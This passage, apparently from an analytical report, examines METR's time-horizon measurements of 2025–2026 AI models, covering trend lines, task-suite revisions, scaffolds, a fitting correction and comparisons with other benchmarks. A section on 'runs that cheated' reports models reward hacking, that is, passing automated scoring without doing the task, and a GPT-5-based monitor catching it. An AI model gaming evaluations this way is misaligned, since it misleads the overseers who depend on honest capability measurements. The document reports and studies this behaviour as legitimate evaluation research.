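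All five record-setting models beat the seven-month line by at least 20%. Of the other six, three Anthropic models are on the line or slightly above it, and would ordinarily count as on trend. The remaining three reached half of the seven-month prediction or less, including the two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. Someone who saw only the record-setting models would conclude that AI was running ahead of the seven-month line. The median of all eleven models is also above the line but closer to it, at 116% of the prediction.

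Counting only record-setting models cannot produce the trend by itself, because a new record only has to beat the old one by a minute, so a run of records can easily fall below an exponential line. If progress had stalled after o3, the months to November would have brought no records, or records of 95 and 96 minutes. Setting aside weaker models is right for judging what the best available system can do, but not for predicting the next release, which people tended to ask about each time a new model came out.

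The same limit applies to a more careful test from October 2026 in *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether coding agents will lead companies to build software instead of buying it. Malo, Yu and Qiu fitted a trend only to frontier models released before February 2025, then compared it with the eight frontier models that followed. All eight were above the prediction, and the median model had 3.6 times the predicted horizon. This test avoids the circularity of refitting the trend to the models being tested, and it is strong evidence that frontier models advanced faster than the older trend predicted.

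That ratio can't settle how 2025 models compared with the trend, for two reasons. First, it includes models released as late as April 2026, and small differences in pace compound over time. The four-month line is almost twice as high as the seven-month line after nine months and 2.8 times as high after fourteen. Second, all eight models were frontier models, so the comparison leaves out models like Gemini 2.5 Pro. Malo and colleagues list model selection, changes in the task mix and benchmark measurement as possible influences on the result.

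### Anthropic's series and OpenAI's

Following one developer at a time removes part of the selection problem, because a company's next model counts whether or not it beats a rival's. METR did this for a projection in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, estimating the growth rate from OpenAI's models alone.

On the January list, the time horizons of OpenAI's models grew from 94 minutes for o3 to 138 for GPT-5 and 173 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That is a factor of 1.84 in 217 days, or a doubling time of about 247 days, which is slower than the seven-month line. Anthropic's models grew from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 122 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also in 217 days. That is a factor of 2.18, or a doubling time of about 193 days.

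So for most of 2025 OpenAI had the longer horizons but was improving more slowly on this measure. The starting point again explains part of this, since its series begins with the unusually strong o3. If the series begins with o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes in December 2024, the doubling time up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max falls to about 162 days.

Anthropic's figures depend even more on which models are included. The 193-day figure comes from its mid-sized Sonnet models. The time horizon of its larger Opus models rose from 86 minutes in May to 114 in August and 289 in November, which implies a doubling time of about 106 days. Most of that growth came from Opus 4.5, and the interval around its estimate is very wide. If its true horizon were at the lower end, 110 minutes, it would be about the same as the Opus horizon in August.

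CivAI warned against concluding from the chart that OpenAI was simply ahead. METR measures only public models, and CivAI thought OpenAI was more willing than Anthropic or Google to release models that spend many minutes on a response. It supposed that Anthropic and Google had comparable internal models but held them back because of cost or a shortage of computing power. CivAI offered no evidence for those internal models, and Anthropic's publicly released Opus 4.5 soon took the lead. Still, in any series built from releases, a company's pricing and release schedule affect the slope along with its research.

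### Did the models cluster on the line?

When both lines are drawn from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, seven of the eleven models fell between the seven-month and four-month lines, without clustering on either. Claude Opus 4.5 was above both lines, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking were far below both. It is fair to say that the leading 2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI stayed on trend, provided that "trend" means the whole band between the two lines, which was almost a factor of two wide by November.

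The measurements also do not show which line fit better. GPT-5 was closer to the four-month line in August, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were closer to the seven-month line in the autumn, and Opus 4.5 was slightly above the four-month line at the end of November. Every model that set a record was above the seven-month line, and all of them except Opus 4.5 were below the four-month line.

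## How far a single estimate can be trusted

METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be on trend based on an estimated time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. When METR recalculated the estimate under other assumptions, the results ranged from under an hour to more than five hours.

| Change to the calculation | 50% horizon | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None (METR's estimate) | 2 h 42 min (1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min) | – |
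| Remove seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min | +28% |
| Count reward hacks as successes | about 3 h 50 min | about +40% |
| Make both changes | about 5 h 15 min (2 h to 17 h 24 min) | about +95% |
| Use OpenAI's Codex scaffold | under 1 h | −63% or more |

The lowest and highest estimates would place the model very differently on the trend. A horizon under an hour is about what Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nine months earlier, while 5 hours 15 minutes is above even the four-month line's prediction of 4 hours 17 minutes. Neither comparison is quite fair, though, because a change of method should also apply to the starting model.

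### Faulty tasks

Many benchmarks stop being informative at high scores because the remaining unsolved tasks are broken rather than hard. To check for this, METR's staff read many of the failed runs of an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Some failures looked genuine, but others came from tasks that had ambiguous instructions or assumed tools the agent didn't have. Removing the seven tasks METR identified as problematic lengthened the model's estimated horizon by 46 minutes.

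The corrected figure is not necessarily better, because the reviewers looked only at failures. They could find tasks that were unfairly hard but not tasks that were too easy, and METR called the procedure highly biased for this reason.

Removing the same seven tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28% too, from 2 hours 17 minutes to roughly 2 hours 55 minutes, so GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was still just under a fifth longer. A faulty task that every model fails makes the absolute estimates too low but hardly affects comparisons between models.

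### Runs that cheated

METR used a monitor built on GPT-5 to look for reward hacking, where an agent passes the automatic scoring without doing the task. The monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of those as cheating. At a similar threshold, the monitor caught 95% of a collection of known cheats by other models, so it probably missed few here unless the new model cheated in new ways.

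Marking those 14 cheating runs as failures lowered the estimate by about an hour and the top of the interval from ten hours to six, even though they were fewer than 4% of the 385 runs. The runs covered 97 tasks, with about four attempts at each, so the 14 amount to only three or four tasks' worth of results.

METR has good reason to count a run as a failure when the agent exploits a bug in the scoring, since the agent has not done the work. But this rule can understate ability, because the agent might have solved the task honestly if no cheat had been available. Discarding these runs avoids that problem but leaves less data.

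Models also differ in how often they cheat, so the choice of how to count cheating runs can change a ranking, unlike the removal of faulty tasks. The clearest case is from June 2026, when METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. The model's estimated horizon was about 11.3 hours when cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours when they were excluded, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The choice changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with about 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

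### The scaffold and the token budget

METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of under an hour in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, worse than in METR's usual scaffold, even though OpenAI had tuned the model for Codex. A simple scaffold with autocompaction, which condenses the agent's history when it grows too long, also did worse than METR's usual scaffold. The size of these gaps is uncertain because the tests did not use exactly the same tasks as the main evaluation. METR suspected that Codex suits a different way of working from the one METR's tasks require.

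A cleaner comparison from February 2026 supports that explanation. METR (2026) ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before one is carried out. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of statistical resamples. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's Claude Code beat a basic METR scaffold in 50.7% of resamples. Neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted, although these runs had no user. People mostly use Codex and Claude Code interactively and correct the agent as it works, while METR's agents work alone.

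So the figure of under an hour is probably a poor guide to the model's ability. A poor scaffold can still make an estimate too low, but no scaffold can add ability that the model lacks. METR tries a few set-ups, and a better one may exist. METR thought this was possible for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but unlikely to change its conclusion that the model posed little risk.

The token budget is a smaller concern. METR's limit of 32 million tokens was high partly because OpenAI's interface for this model could not return several candidate replies to one request, so each action used more tokens. The large budget therefore doesn't mean that METR tested the model more generously than its predecessors.

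To check whether a larger token budget would raise a model's time horizon, METR recalculated the horizon at each level of token use, counting runs still unfinished at that point as failures. If the horizon has levelled off by the end of the budget, more tokens would add little. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained little beyond 5 million tokens. The horizon for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the preliminary result was nearly the same.

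### What the interval covers

METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 75 to 350 minutes, a factor of about 2.2 on either side of the estimate. METR uses the same kind of resampling as for the interval on the trend's slope, and takes the middle 95% of the resampled horizons.

This procedure estimates how much the horizon would vary if METR had assembled a different set of tasks of the same kind. It overstates how much the horizon would vary if METR ran the same tasks again, though reruns do change it. A second evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the original tasks, using new evaluation software, gave 164 minutes, compared with 122 in the first.

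Some resamples omit the faulty tasks, so the interval partly accounts for them. But every resample uses the same scaffold and the same rule on cheating, so the interval doesn't cover those choices. In the table above, only the Codex result falls outside METR's original interval. That is partly luck, because the interval for this model was wide enough to contain an estimate almost twice as high.

The resampling also treats the human time for each task as exact. METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Where METR's researchers had guessed a task's time, 80% of the guesses fell within a factor of four. In a simulation that added more of this noise and extrapolated back to zero noise, METR found little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, which include GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

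Only 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the original suite had a completion time measured from a person, and the rest were estimated. METR acknowledged that if its estimates for long tasks were systematically too high or too low, it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Random errors largely cancel across many tasks, but a consistent bias in the estimates for the longest tasks would raise or lower the horizons of the strongest models without affecting those of weaker models.

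Other conventions affect all models in roughly the same way. Using the ordinary mean of the human times, instead of the geometric mean, would make the averages about 25% longer. Faster engineers would have produced shorter times. These choices change how much human work "2 hours 42 minutes" represents, but they affect the slope of the trend much less.

### Why models share their errors

Because all the models attempt the same tasks, an unusually easy or hard set shifts their estimated horizons in the same direction. Two models can therefore have overlapping intervals and still differ reliably.

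*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post from April 2026, complained that METR's confidence intervals could not separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a plainly better model released 15 months later. LawrenceC, a METR employee, replied that most of the uncertainty came from the task suite and that differences between models were generally significant. He conceded that METR needed a better way to present the uncertainty.

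That defence works for large differences, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's lead over GPT-5 is 18%, and METR's author thought differences of 10 to 20% were not worth caring about. On the seven-month line, the horizon grows by 20% in about eight weeks, so two good models released a couple of months apart will often be too close to rank, even if both are exactly on the line.

### How few tasks measured the progress of 2025

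The record horizon was between one and four hours for almost all of 2025. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, counts only 14 tasks of that length in METR's data, six of them between two and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours and on none of the longer ones. The fitted curve balanced the two results and gave a horizon of just under an hour. The post suggests that the zero came from the type of task, since most of the six were cybersecurity contests and AI companies may have avoided training models in cybersecurity for safety reasons.

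More attempts at the same 14 tasks would not make the estimate much more precise, because a model gets the same result on many tasks every time. If it always passes a third of the tasks, always fails a third and passes the rest half the time, much as GPT-5 did near its horizon, its average success rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points over 14 tasks and about 17 over six. For a curve as steep as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, a horizon estimate from those 14 tasks alone would be uncertain by a factor of roughly three in either direction.

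METR's interval is narrower than that because the logistic curve also uses the results on shorter and longer tasks. The extra precision depends on the curve being a good fit, so a reader who doubts the fit should use a wider interval. One reader of the post re-estimated the horizons with a method that uses only tasks of similar length, and got somewhat wider intervals but a similar overall trend.

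Another commenter compared the horizons with the models' raw scores. By this count, o3 passed 66% of the whole suite, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. On METR's January list, GPT-5's horizon is 47% longer than o3's, and Opus 4.5's is more than twice as long as GPT-5's. Each additional percentage point, or fewer than two tasks out of 170, therefore corresponds to a horizon about 10 to 16% longer, so GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's lead over GPT-5 amounts to a few tasks at most.

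Critics also cited Grok 4, which failed some tasks that take people two to four seconds and some that take two to four minutes, and did badly on the six that take two to four hours. The failures on trivial tasks probably lengthened its 50% horizon by flattening the curve, but the failures on the two-to-four-hour tasks shortened it, so the estimate of 109 minutes could be too high or too low.

METR later tested whether to fit a separate slope for each model. It left out one family of tasks at a time and compared how well different curves predicted the missing results. Curves with a single slope shared by all models did best. The unusual flatness of Grok 4's curve may therefore be partly noise, although the test covered models in general and doesn't show whether this is true of Grok 4.

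*How to game the METR plot* also warns that companies could train on the topics of these few tasks, because METR's published task list describes them. Companies might do this without aiming at METR's chart, since they have commercial reasons to improve at machine learning and cybersecurity. About 15% of METR's enlarged suite is public, and leaving out the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5 to 10%. Leaked answers are therefore an unlikely explanation for the results of 2025, but this check cannot detect training on similar tasks.

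METR did not dispute that it had too few long tasks. A METR author listed the number of tasks among the measure's main weaknesses and wrote that the suite had been large enough at first but was running short of tasks longer than two hours. Making more is slow, and according to METR staff, the incomplete set of human timings for HCAST and RE-Bench alone took several researcher-years.

### Whether the suite had run out of hard tasks

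A suite also stops showing progress once it is saturated, meaning that the best models already pass nearly everything they can. In November 2025 the suite had relatively few tasks left that models could not complete, but METR did not think it was saturated. To test this, METR calculated the horizon of an imaginary composite agent that matches the best real agent's result on each task. That horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven faulty tasks.

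If some agent has completed a task, the task must be possible. An agent that could complete every such task would have an estimated time horizon of about 10 hours, so the suite could still measure horizons longer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2 hours 42 minutes, or the 5 hours 15 minutes under the most generous scoring.

The composite figure is biased upwards because it uses the luckiest agent for each task, chosen after the results are in, and some of the winning runs may have involved cheating. METR doubted that any agent with a single attempt per task could come close to it. Even a ceiling well below 10 hours would have been above GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's estimated horizon. The composite test shows that the suite could measure a longer horizon, but coverage was still thin, and the estimate at two or three hours depended on a handful of tasks.

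This margin did not last. METR now warns on its dashboard that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with a title that also described capabilities as getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

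### A checklist for a new estimate

- Read the interval first. If it contains the predictions of both trend lines, the estimate cannot show which line is right.
- Check that any figures you compare come from the same version of the task suite.
- Treat a gap of 20% or less between two models as a tie, and look at the change over six months or more instead.
- Look for the number of runs that METR rescored as cheating, and for the horizon with those runs as successes. If the two horizons differ by more than about a factor of two, neither is a safe basis for a comparison.
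- Find out which scaffold METR used and whether it tried others. A result from a scaffold that METR had little time to adjust is closer to a minimum.
- See whether the horizon was still rising when the tokens ran out.
- Count the tasks within a factor of two of the estimated horizon, and see what they are about. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading every horizon next to diagnostic plots, and a plot of success rate by task length would have revealed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's zero between two and four hours.
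- Compare the upper end of the interval with the longest tasks in the suite. Beyond that length the fitted curve is extrapolating.
- Look for evidence from outside the suite, such as the two long projects that METR scored by hand for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

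## Whether the result holds on a larger task suite and on other benchmarks

The finding that the 2025 models were on trend came from 170 tasks, only 14 of which take people eight hours or more. In January 2026 METR replaced that suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, and used it to remeasure 14 of its 33 models. Among the 2025 models, GPT-5's time horizon changed the most, rising from 138 minutes to 214. The leading models were mostly between the trend lines for seven-month and four-month doubling times on the original suite, but most are above both lines on the new one.

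### What changed in the suite

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The added tasks all come from HCAST, the largest of the original task sets, and had not passed METR's quality checks in time for the 2025 paper. The removals and updates generally dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, or tasks that an agent could easily pass by cheating. METR also revised the human time for 26 of the updated tasks.

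The suite now has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, which matters most for the strongest models. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times its estimate on the original suite and is 2.3 times on the new one. The extra tasks barely narrowed GPT-5's interval, and its top is still about four times its bottom. Opus 4.5's original results were also uneven. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* noted that it passed about a quarter of the tasks of two to four hours and about half of those of four to sixteen, a pattern that a curve falling with task length cannot fit.

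People have completed only five of the 31 new long tasks under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. In its later analysis of the method, METR argued that the longest estimates are probably too long, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Capping task lengths at eight hours lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15% and changed those of older models less. If the capped lengths are more accurate, the enlarged suite slightly overstates recent growth.

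METR also switched the software that runs the tests from Vivaria, which it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

### The new estimates, and what moved them

The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals where METR's January announcement listed them. METR added the new GPT-5.1-Codex-Max figure, about 3 hours 57 minutes, on 3 February. All the figures for the enlarged suite predate a correction that METR made in March 2026.

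| Model | Original suite | Enlarged suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 (81–411) | 237 | +37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Each new estimate is inside the model's old interval. Claude Opus 4.1's estimate fell instead, from 114 minutes to about 101, level with Opus 4, so the enlarged suite removes its few days as record holder in August 2025.

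METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and a relatively small part to the new software. To check the software's effect, it ran five models on the original tasks under both systems. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, and the other three models showed no significant difference. Only three individual tasks had a significant gap between the systems.

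o3 is the best-documented case, since METR tried all four combinations. On the original tasks it reached 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect. On the new tasks it reached 116 and 119. The new tasks therefore lengthened its horizon by 23% under the old software and by 53% under the new, and the gap between the two systems vanished. With results that uneven, the split between tasks and software is only approximate.

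METR published no such breakdown for GPT-5, so it's unclear how much of the 55% comes from the tasks. Noise could explain a fair part of it. When METR reran the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third, even though its scores did not differ significantly between the two systems.

### GPT-5 against the lines again

The earlier comparison can be repeated on the enlarged suite, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's new figure of 60 minutes and using the same doubling times of 212 and 122 days. Horizons are in minutes and again predate the March correction.

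| Model | Days after 24 February 2025 | Seven-month line | Four-month line | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51 | 71 | 80 | 121 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 87 | 80 | 98 | 101 |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 103 | 152 | 214 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 267 | 144 | 274 | 237 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 268 | 144 | 275 | 237 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 146 | 283 | 320 |
| GPT-5.2 | 290 | 155 | 312 | 394 |

GPT-5's time horizon was almost exactly on the trend line for a four-month doubling time on the original task suite. On the larger suite, it is 41% above that line and more than twice the prediction for a seven-month doubling time. The growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 implies a doubling time of 89 days on the larger suite, compared with 126 days on the original.

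Extrapolating from o3 still makes GPT-5 look less impressive, but the larger suite changes this comparison too. A seven-month doubling time predicts a horizon of 175 minutes for GPT-5, and a four-month doubling time predicts 230. The measured horizon of 214 minutes is much closer to the four-month prediction, whereas on the original suite GPT-5 was on the seven-month line.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also moves up, from about two thirds of the four-month prediction to 86%, but its lead over GPT-5 shrinks from 25% to 11%. METR had called it an on-trend improvement over GPT-5. That description fits even less well on the enlarged suite, because an 11% gain in 104 days would mean a doubling time of almost two years.

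The larger suite also changes the comparison between generations of OpenAI's models. When GPT-5 came out, Epoch AI calculated that its horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, and that GPT-4's had been 36 times GPT-3's. It judged both steps consistent with the long-run trend. On the larger suite, GPT-4's horizon drops to 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5's is about 61 times as long. METR has not rerun GPT-3, so there is no matching figure for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

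The new list has a larger gap in coverage than the old one because METR left out Grok 4, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. Most of the weaker results of 2025 came from these models, so the enlarged suite is a better guide to the leading models than to the typical release.

### The revised doubling times

| Models in the fit | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
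|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days* |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

*Uses original-suite figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The long-run estimate did not change, but this is weak confirmation because METR reused the original suite's results for the three oldest models, which strongly influence the slope of the fitted line. The fit since 2023 uses only new measurements, and METR estimates that progress over that period is about 20% faster than the original suite showed. The new line is steeper because the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose.

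METR's new estimate of the doubling time since 2023 falls inside the old interval. METR noted that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval describes what an entirely new set of tasks might show, and the two suites share most of their tasks. Its explanation for the change is that the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The doubling time therefore depends partly on the suite, so any comparison of the 2025 models with "the METR trend" has to specify which suite the trend came from.

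Comparing time horizons measured on one task suite with a trend line fitted to another gives odd results. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, the line with an 89-day doubling time predicts 215 minutes for GPT-5, almost exactly the measured 214, but GPT-5 was one of the models used to fit that line. The same line predicts about eight hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which reached half of that. The model therefore falls far below the fastest published trend, although the same data put it 65% above the trend with a seven-month doubling time.

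### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in how it fitted the success curves. The fit should choose the horizon h and the slope β that make the observed results most likely. The code also subtracted a penalty proportional to β². This common technique, called regularization, had no good justification here, and it made every curve a little too flat.

METR explained that this affected horizons differently depending on the model's strength. Nearly all the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a flatter curve through those results reaches 50% at a longer task length, which makes the estimated horizon too long. Estimates for weak models were too short, and those for models in between were hardly affected. The 80% horizons were generally too short.

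Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that lists values from METR's data file as of October 2026, shows the size of the change:

| Model | 50% horizon, first published on enlarged suite | 50% horizon, corrected (95% interval) | 80% horizon, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | about 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | about 49 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 h 34 min | about 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | about 66 min |
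| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 14.5 h | about 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | about 70 min |

The corrections are 8%, 10% and 17%, and they are larger for stronger models. GPT-5 and o3 have shorter horizons than any of these three, so the error should have affected them less, and the conclusions above should still hold. The doubling time since 2023 also barely changed. METR's current fit, which also includes newer models, gives about 129 days (104–158), according to Metavert.

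Many published tables still compare an uncorrected estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 with a corrected estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The ratio between the two models is 2.25 in these tables, but 2.45 if both figures are corrected and 2.7 if neither is. Opus 4.5's estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, and its corrected estimate on the enlarged suite is about 4 hours 54 minutes. These are separate measurements from different tasks and different fits, though they could be mistaken for one measurement rounded differently.

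### Whether the middle of 2025 was slow

METR first published time horizons for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 in February 2026, eleven weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. These estimates help to place the models of mid-2025 in a longer sequence.

The record time horizon rose slowly for part of the year. On the enlarged suite, it went from 121 minutes for o3 in April to 237 minutes for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in mid-November. That is a doubling time of about 224 days, roughly the pace of the seven-month trend. Nearly all of the gain came with GPT-5 in August, and the record hardly moved over the next three and a half months.

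The pause ended within a week. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November, with a horizon 35% longer than the two models before it, and GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December. A few releases this close together can change the apparent pace of a whole year. If the period is extended by three weeks, to run from o3 to GPT-5.2, the doubling time drops from 224 days to 140, close to the average since 2023.

Progress in these months also looks slow because the record rose quickly just before and after them. It doubled in the 51 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, and again in the 56 days between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026.

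The second of those jumps is less certain than it appears. Opus 4.6's interval runs from about 5 hours to 61, and its lower end is below GPT-5.2's estimate. When METR dropped the public tasks, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done well on the five machine-learning tasks of RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate, but five tasks should not move a horizon by 40%. Allowing for noise in the human times might also lower the figure by 25 to 40%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded from the width of the interval that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

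Later models give some reason for caution. Metavert lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 6.4 hours and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at about 5.7. Both were released within a month of Opus 4.6, and their time horizons are close to GPT-5.2's. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached about 17 hours in April, but the suite has almost no tasks that long. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

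The record time horizon grew more slowly from April to mid-November 2025 than before or after, though it kept up with the seven-month doubling trend. It is harder to tell from time horizons alone whether the models themselves improved more slowly. As *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes, the time-horizon chart shows a trend over several years but is too noisy to show a trend between April 2025 and March 2026.

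### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. It uses item response theory, the statistics behind standardized exams, to compare models tested on different benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

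| Record-setting model | Released | Index score | Points per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | – |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 15 |

The table leaves out several smaller records. One of them, set by GPT-5 Pro in October, raised the best score by only 0.3 points in two months. From o3 to Gemini 3 Pro, the index grew by about 10 points a year, roughly 30% below trend. Growth in METR's data was also slow over the same months.

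The index is also uncertain. The 90% interval for o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, which alone would allow a rate of anywhere from 5 to 15 points a year between o3 and GPT-5. The index probably rose more slowly in the summer and autumn, but it could still have risen at a steady 14 points a year.

The two measures agree much less about individual models. Google's June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 145.8 on the index, well above Claude Opus 4 at 143.0, but METR measured its horizon at less than half of Opus 4's. In November, Opus 4.5 scored 149.97, no better than GPT-5 in August, though its horizon was 50% longer. Kimi K2 Thinking came within a point of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the index but had about half the horizon. The index makes Google look strong in 2025 and Anthropic look behind, while METR's list gives nearly the opposite impression.

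These differences are plausible because the index also tests knowledge and short problems, where Google's models are strong, while METR's suite is mostly software work.

### Predicting horizons from other benchmarks

In December 2025, Epoch used its index to predict the time horizons of three models for which METR had not yet reported results. Aigazine's *Epoch data shows Gemini 3 Pro leads* listed the predictions as 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, and described the method as very accurate.

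METR's measurements put the models in a different order. Opus 4.5, which was predicted to have the shortest horizon of the three, reached 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, 85% more than predicted. On the enlarged suite, GPT-5.2 had the longest horizon and Gemini 3 Pro the shortest. All three predictions were still within a factor of two of the measurements, and METR's own intervals extend about that far on either side. The index can therefore roughly locate the frontier before METR reports, but it cannot show which company's model has the longest horizon.

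Later attempts ran into another difficulty, which is that a prediction made from a company's own index depends on which benchmarks the company happened to run. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* used scores from Anthropic's internal version of the index. Anthropic based Opus 4.8's score on 11 evaluations, where earlier launches had used 25. The scores of all the older models shifted slightly, so the author had to work out the relationship between the index and METR's horizons again.

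### Whether other measures sped up too

The four-month line was based on only seven frontier models when METR published it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up on Epoch's own index, METR's horizons on the enlarged suite, a combined index of maths benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

To test which shape of curve predicts best, Epoch fitted eight kinds, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each series and checked each fit against the models released over the following six months. It then added one more model to the fitted data and repeated the process. Epoch fitted the logarithms of METR's time horizons, so a straight line there means a constant doubling time.

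On three of the four measures, a single straight line fit the data since 2023 poorly. The best fit used one line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch got the same overall result when it replaced the record-setting models with the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including the disappointing ones.

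This is good support for a steeper line since 2024, and the 2025 models match what that line predicts. The exact pace is still uncertain, because several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well. The measures also disagree on when progress sped up and by how much. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in the index in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons in October.

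WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. Epoch suggests this as one possible explanation, and adds that the test might have missed a change because only about a year of data predates reasoning models.

One objection applies to the three measures that agree. *General capability and capabilities generally*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmarks are not independent of the models, because people write tests that current models can nearly pass and companies then train towards them. The speed-up in both the index and the horizons may therefore be an artefact of how they are measured. This is hard to dismiss, and WeirdML, the one measure outside the usual training targets, is some evidence for it. Even if the objection is right, 2025's models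 kept pace on the kinds of test that had set the trend.

### Horizons in other fields

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* examined whether software was a special case. It fitted the same logistic curve to published scores on nine existing benchmarks for which METR could estimate how long people need. Where a benchmark reported only one overall score per model, METR could not fit the slope, β, and assumed it was 0.6. On METR's own suite, this shortcut usually gave horizons within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two.

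| Field | 50% horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, maths contests, programming, METR's own suite | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not comparable | About 20 months |

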